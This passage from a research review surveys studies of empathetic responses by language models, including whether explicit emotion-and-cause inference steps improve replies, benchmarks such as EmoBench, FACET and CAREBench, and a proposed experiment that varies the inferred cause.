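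### Messages that call for empathy and information

Empathy can also take the place of a useful answer, even when it is appropriate. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested 18 models on 230 invented messages. In one, a user who has lost their job, is scared and has two months of savings asks what to do first. To score a reply, raters imagined deleting every purely supportive sentence and checked whether a useful answer remained. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, failed on 54% of the messages that combined distress with a practical constraint, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on none of them.

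The opposite failure, giving unrequested advice in place of empathy, was more persistent. In 35 of the messages, the user wanted only empathy. The small model Mistral 7B gave advice instead 42% of the time, and the much stronger DeepSeek-V3 did so 23% of the time, although it never failed in the other direction. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did so for two messages, or about 6%. A model can evidently be good at giving distressed people practical help and still not recognize when they don't want it.

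When a message contained neither distress nor a practical obstacle, fewer than 1% of replies failed. Models may still have offered needless sympathy in the replies that passed. A reply that first told the user they weren't broken and then answered the question fully would pass, because the answer would remain after the sympathy was deleted.

The framework would give two yeses both to the frightened jobseeker and to someone who just wants to vent, so its labels can't show which of them also wants advice. This matters less on a medical website, where nearly everyone has a question, but a general chatbot would need a third judgement about whether the person wants advice. *Inform, Coach, Relate, Listen* (2026) labels emotional and informational needs separately in questions from people caring for someone with dementia. It found both needs in 42.0% of the questions, only an informational need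 in 35.5%, only an emotional need in 17.3%, and neither in 5.2%. About two in five questions therefore showed no emotional need, even though the caring role is so stressful.

### Choosing by topic or by degree

Setting the tone by topic is a simpler alternative to judging each message. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, compared models that are always warm with models whose tone depends on the task. An instruction to be warm in every reply cut GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on trivia questions from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts gave the best trivia score of all the prompts they tried. But the always-warm instruction raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on school mathematics from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the instruction's length and detail also encouraged the model to reason.

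Training models to be warm selectively worsened their replies to messages that did call for empathy. Shi and colleagues trained models on about 16,000 conversations, rewritten either in a warm tone throughout or in a tone that depended on the subject. GPT-4o rated Llama's answers to a set of counselling questions at 3.47 before training, 4.28 after warm training and 3.36 after selective training. Two other models showed the same pattern. The drop may be avoidable, because Shi and colleagues report better results for both empathy and reliability when the training examples matched the test tasks more closely.

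Their rule assigns all medical content a professional tone. That would suit the question about Tylenol but not the patient terrified by a cancer diagnosis. The need for empathy varies at least as much within medicine as between medicine and other subjects, which is a good reason to prefer Randhawa and colleagues' message-by-message approach, despite its unreliable labels.

Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, propose replacing the yes-or-no decision with a scale. They would score the demand for empathy in a message and the supply of it in the reply, using emotional language, perspective-taking and specific personal detail, and then compare the two:

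Appropriateness = 10 − |Demand − α · Supply|

The factor α is less than 1 because people tend to rate a chatbot as less empathetic than a human who uses similar words. If demand is 8, supply is 5 and α is 0.8, the reply's empathy counts as 4, which is too little, and its appropriateness is 6. If demand is 1, the same reply has too much empathy, and its appropriateness is 7.

The proposal is untested, but it directly addresses the problem of degree. Its weakness is that it measures demand from the user's wording. Message C gives specific details but uses no emotional language and doesn't describe the user's feelings, so it would score low on two of the three measures. Juan and colleagues would have to add something like Randhawa and colleagues' cue for serious symptoms before their scale could reflect what a second rise in creatinine might mean to a liver transplant recipient.

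## Whether the extra inference step still helps large models

Even when a message clearly calls for empathy, a system may not need a separate step to infer the emotion and its cause. Researchers designed most of these steps for models too small to do this reliably. A large language model may respond to the shame in message A and its cause without being told to look for them. Some results already suggest this. COMET's inferences raised ChatGPT's empathy rating by only 0.03 in Chen and colleagues' study, and Sibyl's made almost no difference to GPT-4. MvP-ECR produced a large gain in rated empathy, but with a model of 8 billion parameters.

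Yang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Empathetic Response Generation by Augmenting LLMs with Small-scale Empathetic Models*, argued for keeping the step because large models write well but are poor at telling similar emotions apart and at finding what triggered them. In earlier studies, ChatGPT's accuracy was above 80% with six basic emotions but below 40% with the 32 EmpatheticDialogues labels. Yang and colleagues therefore used a small model trained on EmpatheticDialogues to suggest the most likely emotions and possible cause words, which they added to the large model's prompt. The small model's top ten choices included the correct label 87% of the time. Its first choice was right 42% of the time, only slightly better than ChatGPT, even though the small model had been trained on the dataset's labels.

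### Two-stage prompting with ChatGPT

Qian and colleagues (2023) first compared ChatGPT with the specialized systems. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, a definition of the task, guidelines, five example dialogues and the conversation so far. Three annotators rated replies to 100 conversations. ChatGPT scored 4.64 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.89 for Blender and 3.08 for CEM. In direct comparisons for empathy, annotators preferred ChatGPT to CEM 89.3% of the time and CEM 1.3% of the time. CEM had COMET's inferences and ChatGPT did not, so the stronger language model evidently mattered more than the added knowledge.

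That result doesn't show whether ChatGPT itself would benefit from an inference step. Qian and colleagues therefore tried three additions to the plain prompt. One replaced random example dialogues with those closest in meaning to the new conversation. Another added COMET's inferences for the five usual relations. The third, two-stage prompting, told ChatGPT not to reply yet but to think step by step about what the user might be feeling and what situation might have caused it. A second prompt then told it to combine these thoughts with the conversation and reply. Qian and colleagues treat the probability of a reply as the product of two others:

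P(Y | T, G, C) = P(Y | e, s) P(e, s | T, G, C)

Here Y is the reply, T the task definition, G the guidelines, C the conversation so far, e the inferred emotion and s the inferred situation. For message A, e might be "ashamed" and s might be "failed a driving test again". If ChatGPT gives that pair a probability of 0.6 and then gives a particular reply a probability of 0.01, the product is 0.006.

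The equation simplifies the method in two ways. Other pairs of e and s could lead to the same reply, so the full probability is a sum over all of them. The term P(Y | e, s) also leaves out C, although the second prompt includes an instruction to use the conversation. A model that still has the conversation in its input may generate a reply that doesn't depend on the inference, whether the inference is good or bad.

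| Version of ChatGPT | Preferred to plain ChatGPT for empathy | Plain ChatGPT preferred | Two-word BLEU | BERTScore | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 6.19 | 0.873 | 17.12% |
| With similar examples | 26.3% | 25.3% | 7.07 | 0.876 | 19.26% |
| With two-stage prompting | 59.3% | 17.3% | 4.99 | 0.867 | 16.90% |
| With COMET's inferences | 41.7% | 24.3% | 5.31 | 0.870 | 18.29% |

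Human judges clearly preferred two-stage prompting, including for coherence (48.0% to 16.0%) and for the amount of useful information (64.7% to 12.7%), but BLEU, BERTScore and diversity fell. Qian and colleagues explain that extra thinking can make a reply less like the reference reply even when people like it. This is plausible because BLEU is a poor measure of empathy.

Length may explain part of the two-stage method's advantage over plain ChatGPT. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that people tend to rate longer replies as more empathetic whatever they contain, and Qian and colleagues didn't compare replies of equal length. In a published example, the user is sad because the girl of his dreams seems to like someone else, and she is out of the country for a month. Plain ChatGPT's reply is 24 words long and the two-stage reply is 48. The longer reply mentions the user's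 sadness and the girl's absence, and asks how he might approach the conversation.

The inferred emotion also matched the dataset's label only 39% of the time. Some mismatches were probably harmless near-synonyms, but it is still hard to credit the win entirely to accurate inference. Qian and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's guesses with either the true emotion or the true situation. BLEU rose from 4.99 to 5.49 with the emotion and to 5.25 with the situation, while diversity fell to about 16% in both cases. They didn't ask people to judge these replies, so the test can't show whether a correct inference made them more empathetic.

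### RECAP and the size of the model

Srinivasan, Dineen and colleagues (2025) developed *RECAP*, a much more detailed inference step for medical conversations, and tested it on models of three sizes. It draws on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate an event, including how much it matters to them and how much control they have over it. RECAP uses only prompts and needs no training.

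In the main example, a patient is sick from chemotherapy and scared that it won't get better. Their sons keep asking if they are okay, and the patient doesn't know what to tell them. The model works through five stages:

1. It summarizes the situation. Here, the patient has a serious illness and difficult treatment, and feels overwhelmed and anxious.
2. It names three psychological factors and gives each a level, such as low control, moderate support and high uncertainty.
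3. It lists five to seven emotions the patient may feel.
4. It rates each emotion from "very unlikely" to "very likely", on a scale that runs from 0.05 to 0.95. Fear and anxiety get 0.95, guilt 0.75, sadness 0.50 and hope 0.25.
5. It writes a reply that acknowledges the likeliest feelings before offering guidance.

The ratings don't have to add up to 1, which is an improvement on choosing a single label because a patient can be frightened and guilty at once. A clinician can also check the stages for mistakes. In this example, the summary leaves out the sons, although the patient's one practical difficulty is what to tell them. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that an early mistake can distort all the later stages.

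RECAP was compared with a plain prompt, an instruction to act as a supportive clinician, and a simple instruction to analyse the emotions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's open models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The benchmarks were EmoBench, which has questions about what people feel in complicated situations and why, and HealthBench, which scores replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians.

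| Test | Prompt | 8B | 20B | 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBench | Plain | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| EmoBench | "Analyse the emotions" | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| EmoBench | RECAP | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| HealthBench | Plain | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HealthBench | "Analyse the emotions" | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| HealthBench | RECAP | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

On EmoBench, RECAP improved on the plain prompt by about 28% for the smallest model and 5% for the largest. At the two larger sizes, the simple instruction did as well as all five of RECAP's stages. This supports the view that large models already have the ability and need at most a reminder to use it.

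RECAP still led on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional understanding in dialogue that ranks models by Elo rating. It scored about 70 points higher than the plain prompt at 8 billion parameters, and 10 points higher at 120 billion. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 60% and 51% of head-to-head comparisons, so the advantage had almost disappeared in the largest model.

On HealthBench, by contrast, RECAP's gain grew with model size, from 8% for the smallest model to 18% for the largest, by Srinivasan and colleagues' calculation. EmoBench tests whether a model can work out what someone feels, while HealthBench judges the whole reply, so a large model may benefit from the extra stages without needing them to recognize the emotion. Completeness was one of the areas that improved most, which suggests that the stages partly act as a checklist. But RECAP lowered scores for accuracy and following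 instructions at every model size. The largest model scored 0.54 with RECAP and 0.52 when instead told to act as a supportive clinician, a difference well within the reported error.

Two oncology research fellows also rated replies to 25 invented cancer cases. GPT-5 had written the cases from anonymized clinical material, and clinicians had approved them. The fellows didn't know which method had produced which reply. RECAP averaged 3.41 out of 5, compared with 2.93 to 2.95 for the other three prompts. It beat the plain prompt in 76% of cases.

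The fellows barely agreed with each other, which weakens this result. Weighted kappa was 0.09, close to chance. One fellow's ratings averaged 3.50 and the other's 2.61, and Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the low agreement to this difference in strictness. But strictness alone wouldn't change the order in which the fellows ranked the replies, and the correlation between their rankings was only 0.20. In ten longer conversations, RECAP's lead shrank to 3.77 against 3.71, with five wins, four losses and a tie. No patients took part in either test.

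### Structured reasoning in newer systems

In *Following the Trace*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built TRACE, a system that divides the work among four agents, each a separate use of GPT-4o with its own instructions. The first agent chooses among six basic emotions. The second identifies the words that triggered the emotion, summarizes the cause and assigns it to a category. The third looks at similar dialogues from the training data and chooses among EPITOME's three kinds of response. The last writes the reply, also using retrieved examples as models to imitate.

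TRACE beat plain GPT-4o for empathy in 80% of 100 comparisons, but the judge was GPT-4o, and no people rated the replies. Plain GPT-4o also lacked the retrieved examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inference step. When Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, they measured only the diversity of the wording, not empathy. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 48.1% to 46.4% without the cause agent and to 39.0% without retrieval, so the examples affected the wording more than the cause analysis did.

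Ji, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE-ED*, trained the steps into a model instead of requesting them in a prompt. Their main system is based on DeepSeek-7B-Chat. It summarizes the situation, names the emotion, selects a strategy, decides how to carry it out and then replies. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, supplied the missing annotations for EmpatheticDialogues, and three models scored their quality. After training on these examples, the system went through reinforcement learning with the reward

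R = r_format (1 + r_emotion + r_strategy)

Each r is 1 if that part of the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. An output with the right format and emotion but the wrong strategy scores 2, and any output in the wrong format scores 0. No part of the reward directly measures the quality of the reply.

The training improved emotion recognition, with STRIDE-ED predicting the correct emotion 57% of the time, compared with 49% for the best earlier system tested. Training the model without the reasoning steps lowered its one-word BLEU score from 24.7 to 22.6. Annotators preferred STRIDE-ED's empathy to MoEL's, by 46.1% to 23.6%, and to that of two other older systems. Ji and colleagues didn't compare STRIDE-ED with a strong current model replying directly, so these results don't show whether the extra step helps such a model.

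Studies that switch reasoning on and off within one model have mixed results. *The Thinking Therapist* (2025) trained models to deliver acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of psychotherapy. Written reasoning raised the weakest version's therapeutic empathy score by 0.35 points from 4.72. It made no significant difference to the standard instruction-following model or to the best version, which scored 5.76 without reasoning and 5.68 with it.

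*EmoLLM* (2026) offers evidence that the extra step does help, because removing its structured appraisal steps consistently lowered scores for emotional state and empathic appropriateness. *Empathy-R1* (2025) offers weaker evidence. Its structured analysis of emotions, causes and intentions raised METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference reply, only from 0.309 to 0.314.

More reasoning can also make models less accurate. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or intend. Errors were concentrated in the longest answers, and making OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason harder lowered their scores. Chain-of-thought prompting still helped models that had no built-in reasoning. This suggests an extra step is most useful when a model isn't already doing something similar.

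### Better recognition without more empathy

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, tested 17 more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in conversations with simulated users. At each turn, the simulator recorded the user's emotion and intentions. The tested model predicted these under one prompt and replied to the user under another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its empathy. The study tested two open Gemma-4 models both with and without reasoning, using two sets of user profiles, one with demographic details and the other with longer descriptions drawn from conversations with AI assistants.

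| Model and user profiles | Emotion accuracy, without → with reasoning | Empathy out of 100, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, demographic | 34% → 33% | 72.3 → 72.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B, conversational | 14% → 72% | 69.5 → 68.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B, demographic | 33% → 39% | 73.5 → 71.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B, conversational | 14% → 73% | 66.7 → 70.5 |

With the conversational profiles, reasoning made both models about five times as accurate at identifying emotions but hardly changed their empathy scores. This jump may partly reflect trouble with the prediction task itself, such as its long inputs. But accuracy and empathy scores are also mismatched across models. GPT-5.5 had the highest emotion accuracy with the demographic profiles, at 50%, and the lowest empathy score. With the conversational profiles, the largest Qwen3.5 model had the highest empathy score but identified only 13%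 of emotions.

These results show that a model can get much better at naming emotions without sounding more empathetic to a judge. They don't rule out a benefit from an explicit inference step, because the models' predictions never went into the prompt for the reply. The stronger models released since then probably need even less help recognizing emotions.

### What empathy ratings leave out

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark developed by the healthcare company Hippocratic AI with researchers from three universities, had three people and 16 models each write the next reply in 300 emotional-support conversations. Human raters preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of human–model comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, and called the rest ties. This result may seem to leave large models little room to improve. Hippocratic AI's own model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second to GPT-5, which is a reason to want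 an independent replication.

HEART also found that human and model judges agreed on 78.7% of choices, almost the same as the 79.5% agreement between humans. In emotionally ambiguous cases, agreement between humans and models fell to 61.3%. When the two disagreed, models were more likely to favour warm replies that weren't specific to the conversation. Model judges are therefore less reliable in the cases where a good inference about the user should matter most, which further weakens the evidence from TRACE's 80% win.

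Warm replies that seem specific can also follow a formula. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) describes a pattern that alternates advice or information with paraphrases of the user's experience, and occasionally adds validation or encouragement. In one of its two studies, the pattern fit 72% of GPT-4o's replies and 12% of human replies. Such a formula can be helpful, but because it includes paraphrase, mentioning the cause of a user's feelings is weak evidence of understanding.

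Most of these judges were reading about someone else's troubles, as were the participants in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), who rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked the recipients instead. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, chose whether a human or an AI would respond, and rated the reply, always knowing its source. They chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time but rated the AI replies higher.

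In the fourth study, 148 participants each described six situations from their own experience and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. They chose a human 58.4% of the time. Most later returned to rate up to two replies. They rated ChatGPT's replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both for empathy and for making them feel heard. The human replies came from strangers hired online. Each participant's human and AI replies answered different situations, so the gap might partly reflect which problems people were willing to give to an AI.

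We can't use this preference for humans to choose between two versions of the same AI, but it shows that empathy ratings don't capture everything people want. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that he might accept less polished empathy from a close friend. The studies also found that people thought the AI had put more effort into its replies, and that replies seemed more empathetic when they seemed to take more effort. An inference step that makes a reply longer and more detailed could therefore make it seem more empathetic even if the inference is wrong.

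### A correct inference, a reply that uses it, and a user who feels understood

Arguments for the extra inference step often fail to separate three claims that need different evidence: that the inference is correct, that the reply uses it, and that the user is better understood as a result.

Large models often make a reasonable inference with little help, as the near-tie on EmoBench suggests. Even a small model encodes some information about the emotion without being asked to infer it. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed descriptions from EmpatheticDialogues. The best classifier identified the right emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies. Much of the information was therefore available from the wording alone,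 but the model had added some.

It is harder to show that a reply uses the inference. Bollepally and colleagues measured how closely the model's activity matched the pattern for the user's emotion, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The average fell from 0.239 for the user's message to 0.125 for the reply. The biggest drops were for "angry" and "furious", while the match for "grateful" rose. A good reply to a furious person should usually sound less furious than they do, so the drops may not mean that the model stops representing the user's anger as it writes.

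A better test is to change the inference and see whether the reply changes. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a researcher could do this with RECAP by altering an emotion's rating before the model replies, but they report no such test. *ER-EDF* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, comes closer. Giving the system the user's emotion helped little without rules for how to respond to it. Replacing predicted emotions with the true labels improved the full system only marginally on one dataset. The response rules seem to have mattered more there than getting the label exactly right, although the study's automatic measures can't show how a listener would have felt.

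Only the user can say whether they were better understood. Wenger and colleagues asked recipients whether they felt comforted, cared for and validated, which is much better than asking a bystander. But the study's main questions didn't cover whether the reply was right about why the person was upset, and someone can feel comforted by a reply that gets this wrong.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

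The most informative test would use one strong model and change only the inferred cause. People would write about something that had recently upset them, as in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study, and would privately record the reason. The model would suggest several possible causes from the message alone. A researcher would compare these with the private note and pick a correct one and a plausible but wrong one. Because both come from the model's own suggestions, neither gives it facts it couldn't have inferred.

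Each person would receive three replies to the same message, in random order and of similar length. The model would write one with the correct cause in its prompt, one with the wrong cause and one with no cause. For message A, the correct cause might be that the writer's parents had paid for the lessons, and the wrong cause might be that all their friends had passed. The writer would rate how well each reply showed an understanding of them, say whether it had the reason right, and choose which conversation to continue.

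| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Correct cause beats no cause, and wrong cause does worst | The inference helps, and its accuracy matters |
| Correct cause and no cause tie, and wrong cause does worse | The model already infers enough, and a bad inference does harm |
| Correct and wrong causes tie, and both beat no cause | The extra prompting helps for some reason other than better understanding |
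| All three tie | The model ignores the supplied cause, or users don't care about it |

If there were a three-way tie, a researcher could help separate its two explanations by checking whether each reply reflected the cause in its prompt. The published results of Wenger and colleagues' fourth study imply that the difference between a person's two empathy ratings had a standard deviation of about 1 point. If the same held here, about 200 people would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points between any two of the replies.

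## When the feeling or its cause is not stated

Message B, "I'm upset", names a feeling but not its cause. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Towards an Online Empathetic Chatbot with Emotion Causes*, checked how often people leave the cause out. They labelled emotion causes by hand in samples of 8,000 conversations each from EmpatheticDialogues and XiaoAI, a Chinese assistant that had about 78 million monthly users at the time. The speaker began by giving a cause in 89% of the EmpatheticDialogues conversations, but only 7% of the XiaoAI conversations contained one at all.

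Part of this gap may be due to what people use an assistant for. A user who only wants to hear a song has no emotion cause to give, and Li and colleagues don't report how many of the XiaoAI conversations were emotional. If a quarter were, and those contained all the causes, 28% of them would have a cause. That would still be far below 89%, so results on EmpatheticDialogues are a poor guide to how a method will do with people who write to an assistant unprompted.

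### Asking for the cause

Li and colleagues built a chatbot, Emma, that asks for the cause of an emotion when it doesn't find one. In their main example, which opens with the same words as message B, a chatbot that doesn't know the cause replies, "Everything will be OK." One that asks for the cause replies, "Sorry to hear that. What happened?" The user answers that they broke up with someone, so the next reply can be about the breakup.

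To train Emma, Li and colleagues first needed conversations in which a chatbot had prompted users to say more. Psychologists wrote 157 reply templates for sad, angry and joyful messages, using two counselling techniques. Effective questioning asks for more detail, while active listening shows attention and leaves the user room to continue, as in "Don't worry, I'm always here for listening." XiaoAI sent these templates to real users, 62% of whom responded. Annotators then marked the causes of the emotions and wrote an empathetic reply to each exchange, which produced 16,873 conversations.

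Emma is a GPT model trained on this data. Its input contains the conversation, an emotion label, a marker for whether a separate model has found a cause, and the words of the cause. Emma tends to ask or listen if the marker is "None", and to respond to the cause otherwise. The separate model found the annotators' exact cause span 75% of the time.

Li and colleagues also trained a version of Emma without the cause information, so their study is one of the more direct tests of what that information adds. Three raters scored replies to 250 conversations for empathy on a scale from 0 to 2.

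| Measure | Emma | Emma without causes |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy (0 to 2) | 1.43 | 1.24 |
| Relevance (0 to 2) | 1.75 | 1.59 |
| Preferred in direct comparison (53% ties) | 35% | 12% |
| Net approval from live users | 28.5% | 16.9% |

Net approval is likes minus dislikes, divided by the total number of votes. A score of 28.5% means that about 64% of the votes were likes, and 16.9% means that about 58% were. The gain is real but moderate, and it came from a small model from 2021.

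Li and colleagues tested the effect of asking separately. They had two existing systems reply either to users' opening messages or to messages that similar users wrote after receiving a template. Replying to the later messages raised the empathy ratings from 1.02 to 1.17 for one system and from 0.95 to 1.06 for the other, but it didn't guarantee a decent reply. One user said they were unhappy and then, after a template, that their father had beaten them. One of the systems replied that the father had done it because the user hadn't listened to him. Emma said it sounded terrible and asked why and when it had happened.

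Emma's reply is much better, but it also shows a drawback of asking. Emma asks someone who has just disclosed violence for more detail, when it would be more important to find out whether they are safe. Questions also take effort to answer and delay any help the system could give. In Li and colleagues' trial, 38% of users didn't respond to the template, and those who did didn't necessarily give a cause. Experts rated only conversations in which the user had responded, so their ratings can't show how well the approach serves people who don't want to explain.

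Newer models may no longer need a special component for asking people to say more. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) scored simulated support conversations on how well the model encouraged the other person to elaborate. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 all had a median of 5, the top score. GPT-4o had a median of 4 and gave more advice. The scores don't measure whether the models can tell when someone would prefer not to elaborate.

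### How well models infer unstated feelings

A system that could reliably infer what users leave out would need to ask less. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this ability with FACET, a set of 480 items in Chinese and English that covers ten emotional skills. GPT drafted many of the items, and psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and selected them.

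Sixty items test apparent emotions, which a narrator expresses openly. Another 60 test hidden emotions, where sarcasm or politeness hides what the speaker feels. In one hidden-emotion item, Mary discovers that her husband is deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. After he denies it, she says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The experts' answer is dissatisfaction or anger. Models choose from a list of 62 emotions and must match the experts exactly.

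Lv and colleagues tested five more skills, such as exploring a user's feelings and sounding natural, by having models write replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro choose between the two replies in each pair. They converted these choices into Elo ratings. The table shows six of the nine models, with the Chinese result before the English one.

| Model | Apparent emotions, % correct | Hidden emotions, % correct | Conversation, Elo |
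|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67 / 60 | 58 / 32 | 825 / 949 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67 / 60 | 57 / 38 | 1088 / 1041 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67 / 57 | 48 / 33 | 994 / 1079 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61 / 47 | 51 / 26 | 1054 / 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54 / 47 | 50 / 31 | 1252 / 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 / 48 | 38 / 23 | 1214 / 1263 |

All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on apparent ones in both languages. Their mistakes also followed a pattern, as in a workplace scene where a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models detected grievance, whereas the experts saw aversion or dissatisfaction. An empathetic reply based on the models' answer would comfort the colleague, who was challenging the criticism.

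The scores probably understate what the models can do, because even a near-synonym among the 62 options counts as wrong. The large drop in English may also come partly from the test, since Lv and colleagues chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese, although they checked the translations by translating them back. The people in the items are invented, so a correct answer shows agreement with experts, not insight into what someone felt.

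Conversation ratings had little relation to recognition scores. GPT-5 was among the best at recognizing emotions but ranked last in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. Kimi K2 had the lowest English score for hidden emotions but the highest English conversation rating, and it won nearly 99% of its decided English comparisons with GPT-5. When a woman described her husband forgetting their anniversary, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then gave her a structured list of possible solutions. Doubao pointed out that he had remembered a colleague's important date but forgotten hers.

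Some of this gap reflects style, since the judge marked down formulaic wording and longer replies needed a clearer advantage to win. GPT-5 came second in English for helping users manage an emotion, which suggests its advice was often useful. The results still fit Gong and colleagues' finding that newer models' accuracy in naming emotions also did not reliably predict how empathetic they seemed.

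### Comparing inferences with what people said they felt

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models on EXPRESS, their dataset of 33,679 Reddit posts in which the writer named a feeling, usually after "I feel" or "I am". They masked the emotion word, asked the models to fill it in, and treated the writer's own word as the correct answer. The writers had used 251 different emotion words.

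GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31% of the time, or 36% after seeing four similar posts as examples. RoBERTa, a far smaller model designed to fill in missing words, scored 32%. Shu and colleagues also gave credit for a word if it had the same associations with eight basic emotions and two sentiments as the writer's word, so that "furious" would match "angry". With this looser scoring, GPT-4o's score without examples rose only from 31% to 39%. The larger models overused words such as "anxious", "overwhelmed" and "frustrated", and sometimes chose a weaker word than the writer's, such as "afraid" instead of "terrified".

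Telling the models to think step by step didn't help. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 31%, while Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 26% to 20%. Gemma-2-27B's fell from 27% to 15%, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format. More specific instructions may work better. In *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), guiding strong commercial models through steps about what a person believes, intends and feels improved their results on emotion tasks with images and video.

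Exact matching is also a strict test in EXPRESS. Three emotion researchers compared the writer's word with GPT-4o's in 213 posts where the two differed, without knowing which was which. A majority preferred GPT-4o's word in 97 posts and the writer's in 89. All three made the same choice only 36% of the time. GPT-4o's wrong answers were evidently plausible, so anyone but the writer would struggle to catch them.

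EXPRESS only approximates messages with unstated feelings. Everyone who wrote the posts had chosen to name a feeling, and the posts averaged 259 words, so the surrounding text probably revealed more about the feeling than most messages to a chatbot would. The models tested in FACET and EXPRESS are also out of date.

More recent models compare well with human readers. For CAREBench, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) had 1,000 people describe a recent emotional event and report what they had felt. Other people then read 500 of the accounts and guessed what the writers had felt. On negative emotions, the average F1 was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.63 for GPT-5.2 and 0.56 for the human readers. On positive emotions, the human readers did better, scoring 0.62, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude. The models often missed hope and gratitude.

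Human readers are a weak standard, though, because they often misjudge what a writer feels. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues asked 123 people to label the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts. Against these labels, readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer reached an F1 of 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these reached 0.28. Language models of the time reached 0.40. These results suggest that even if Randhawa and colleagues' annotators had agreed about the implied distress in patients' questions, their labels might not have matched what the patients felt. Training models on more labels from onlookers may not fix this. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) found that models trained on such labels predicted people's own reports unreliably on one of two datasets.

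### Why one wrong guess spreads

A doubtful inference does more damage when the rest of the system treats it as a fact. A full calculation of how likely a reply Y is, given the conversation C, averages over every plausible emotion e and situation s:

P(Y | C) = Σ_{e,s} P(Y | e, s, C) P(e, s | C)

Qian and colleagues' two-stage prompt instead picks one pair, ê and ŝ, and generates the reply from P(Y | ê, ŝ, C). This makes little difference for message A, where one pair has nearly all the probability, but it can change the reply to message B. The numbers in this table are invented.

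| Possible emotion and situation | Probability | Probability of "Breakups are so painful" | Probability of "I'm sorry. Do you want to talk about it?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad after a break-up | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Angry with a colleague | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Worried about money | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 |

A system that commits to the most likely pair uses only the first row, where the sentence about breakups has a probability of 0.08 and the open invitation has 0.05. Averaging over all three rows gives the sentence about breakups 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032, while the open invitation stays at 0.05. Committing to one pair therefore favours a reply that has a 60% chance of being about something that didn't happen.

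A longer chain of inferences has more steps that can go wrong. In TRACE, the first of Liu and colleagues' four agents outputs a single emotion label, which all the later agents use. If an angry user says they are "upset" and the first agent labels this "sad", the later agents look for a cause of sadness and choose a strategy to suit it. If each of three steps is right 80% of the time when the previous steps are right, the whole chain is right only about 51% of the time.

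Sun and colleagues' experiments show the same problem in practice. The researchers gave models an explanation of how a person had seen an event, such as who was responsible and how much control the person had. The explanation came either from the person or from the model, which wrote it from the story. The person's own explanation helped the models predict how that person would rate the event on such questions. With the model's explanation, F1 for negative emotions was lower than with the story alone, by 0.10 for GPT-5.2 and 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models tended to use exaggerated emotional language in their explanations, which may have affected their predictions.

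This result raises doubts about methods that insert an explanation of the user's feelings before the reply. The models could already see the story, and writing out their interpretation of it made them less accurate. Even the person's own explanation hardly changed these two models' average F1 for emotion labels, so a correct explanation may not help much either. However, Sun and colleagues measured predictions, not replies, and an explanation might improve a reply even if it doesn't improve a label.

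Averaging across possible situations often produces a stock phrase, the kind of reply that cause detection was meant to prevent. A system needs some way to decide when a specific guess is worth the risk.

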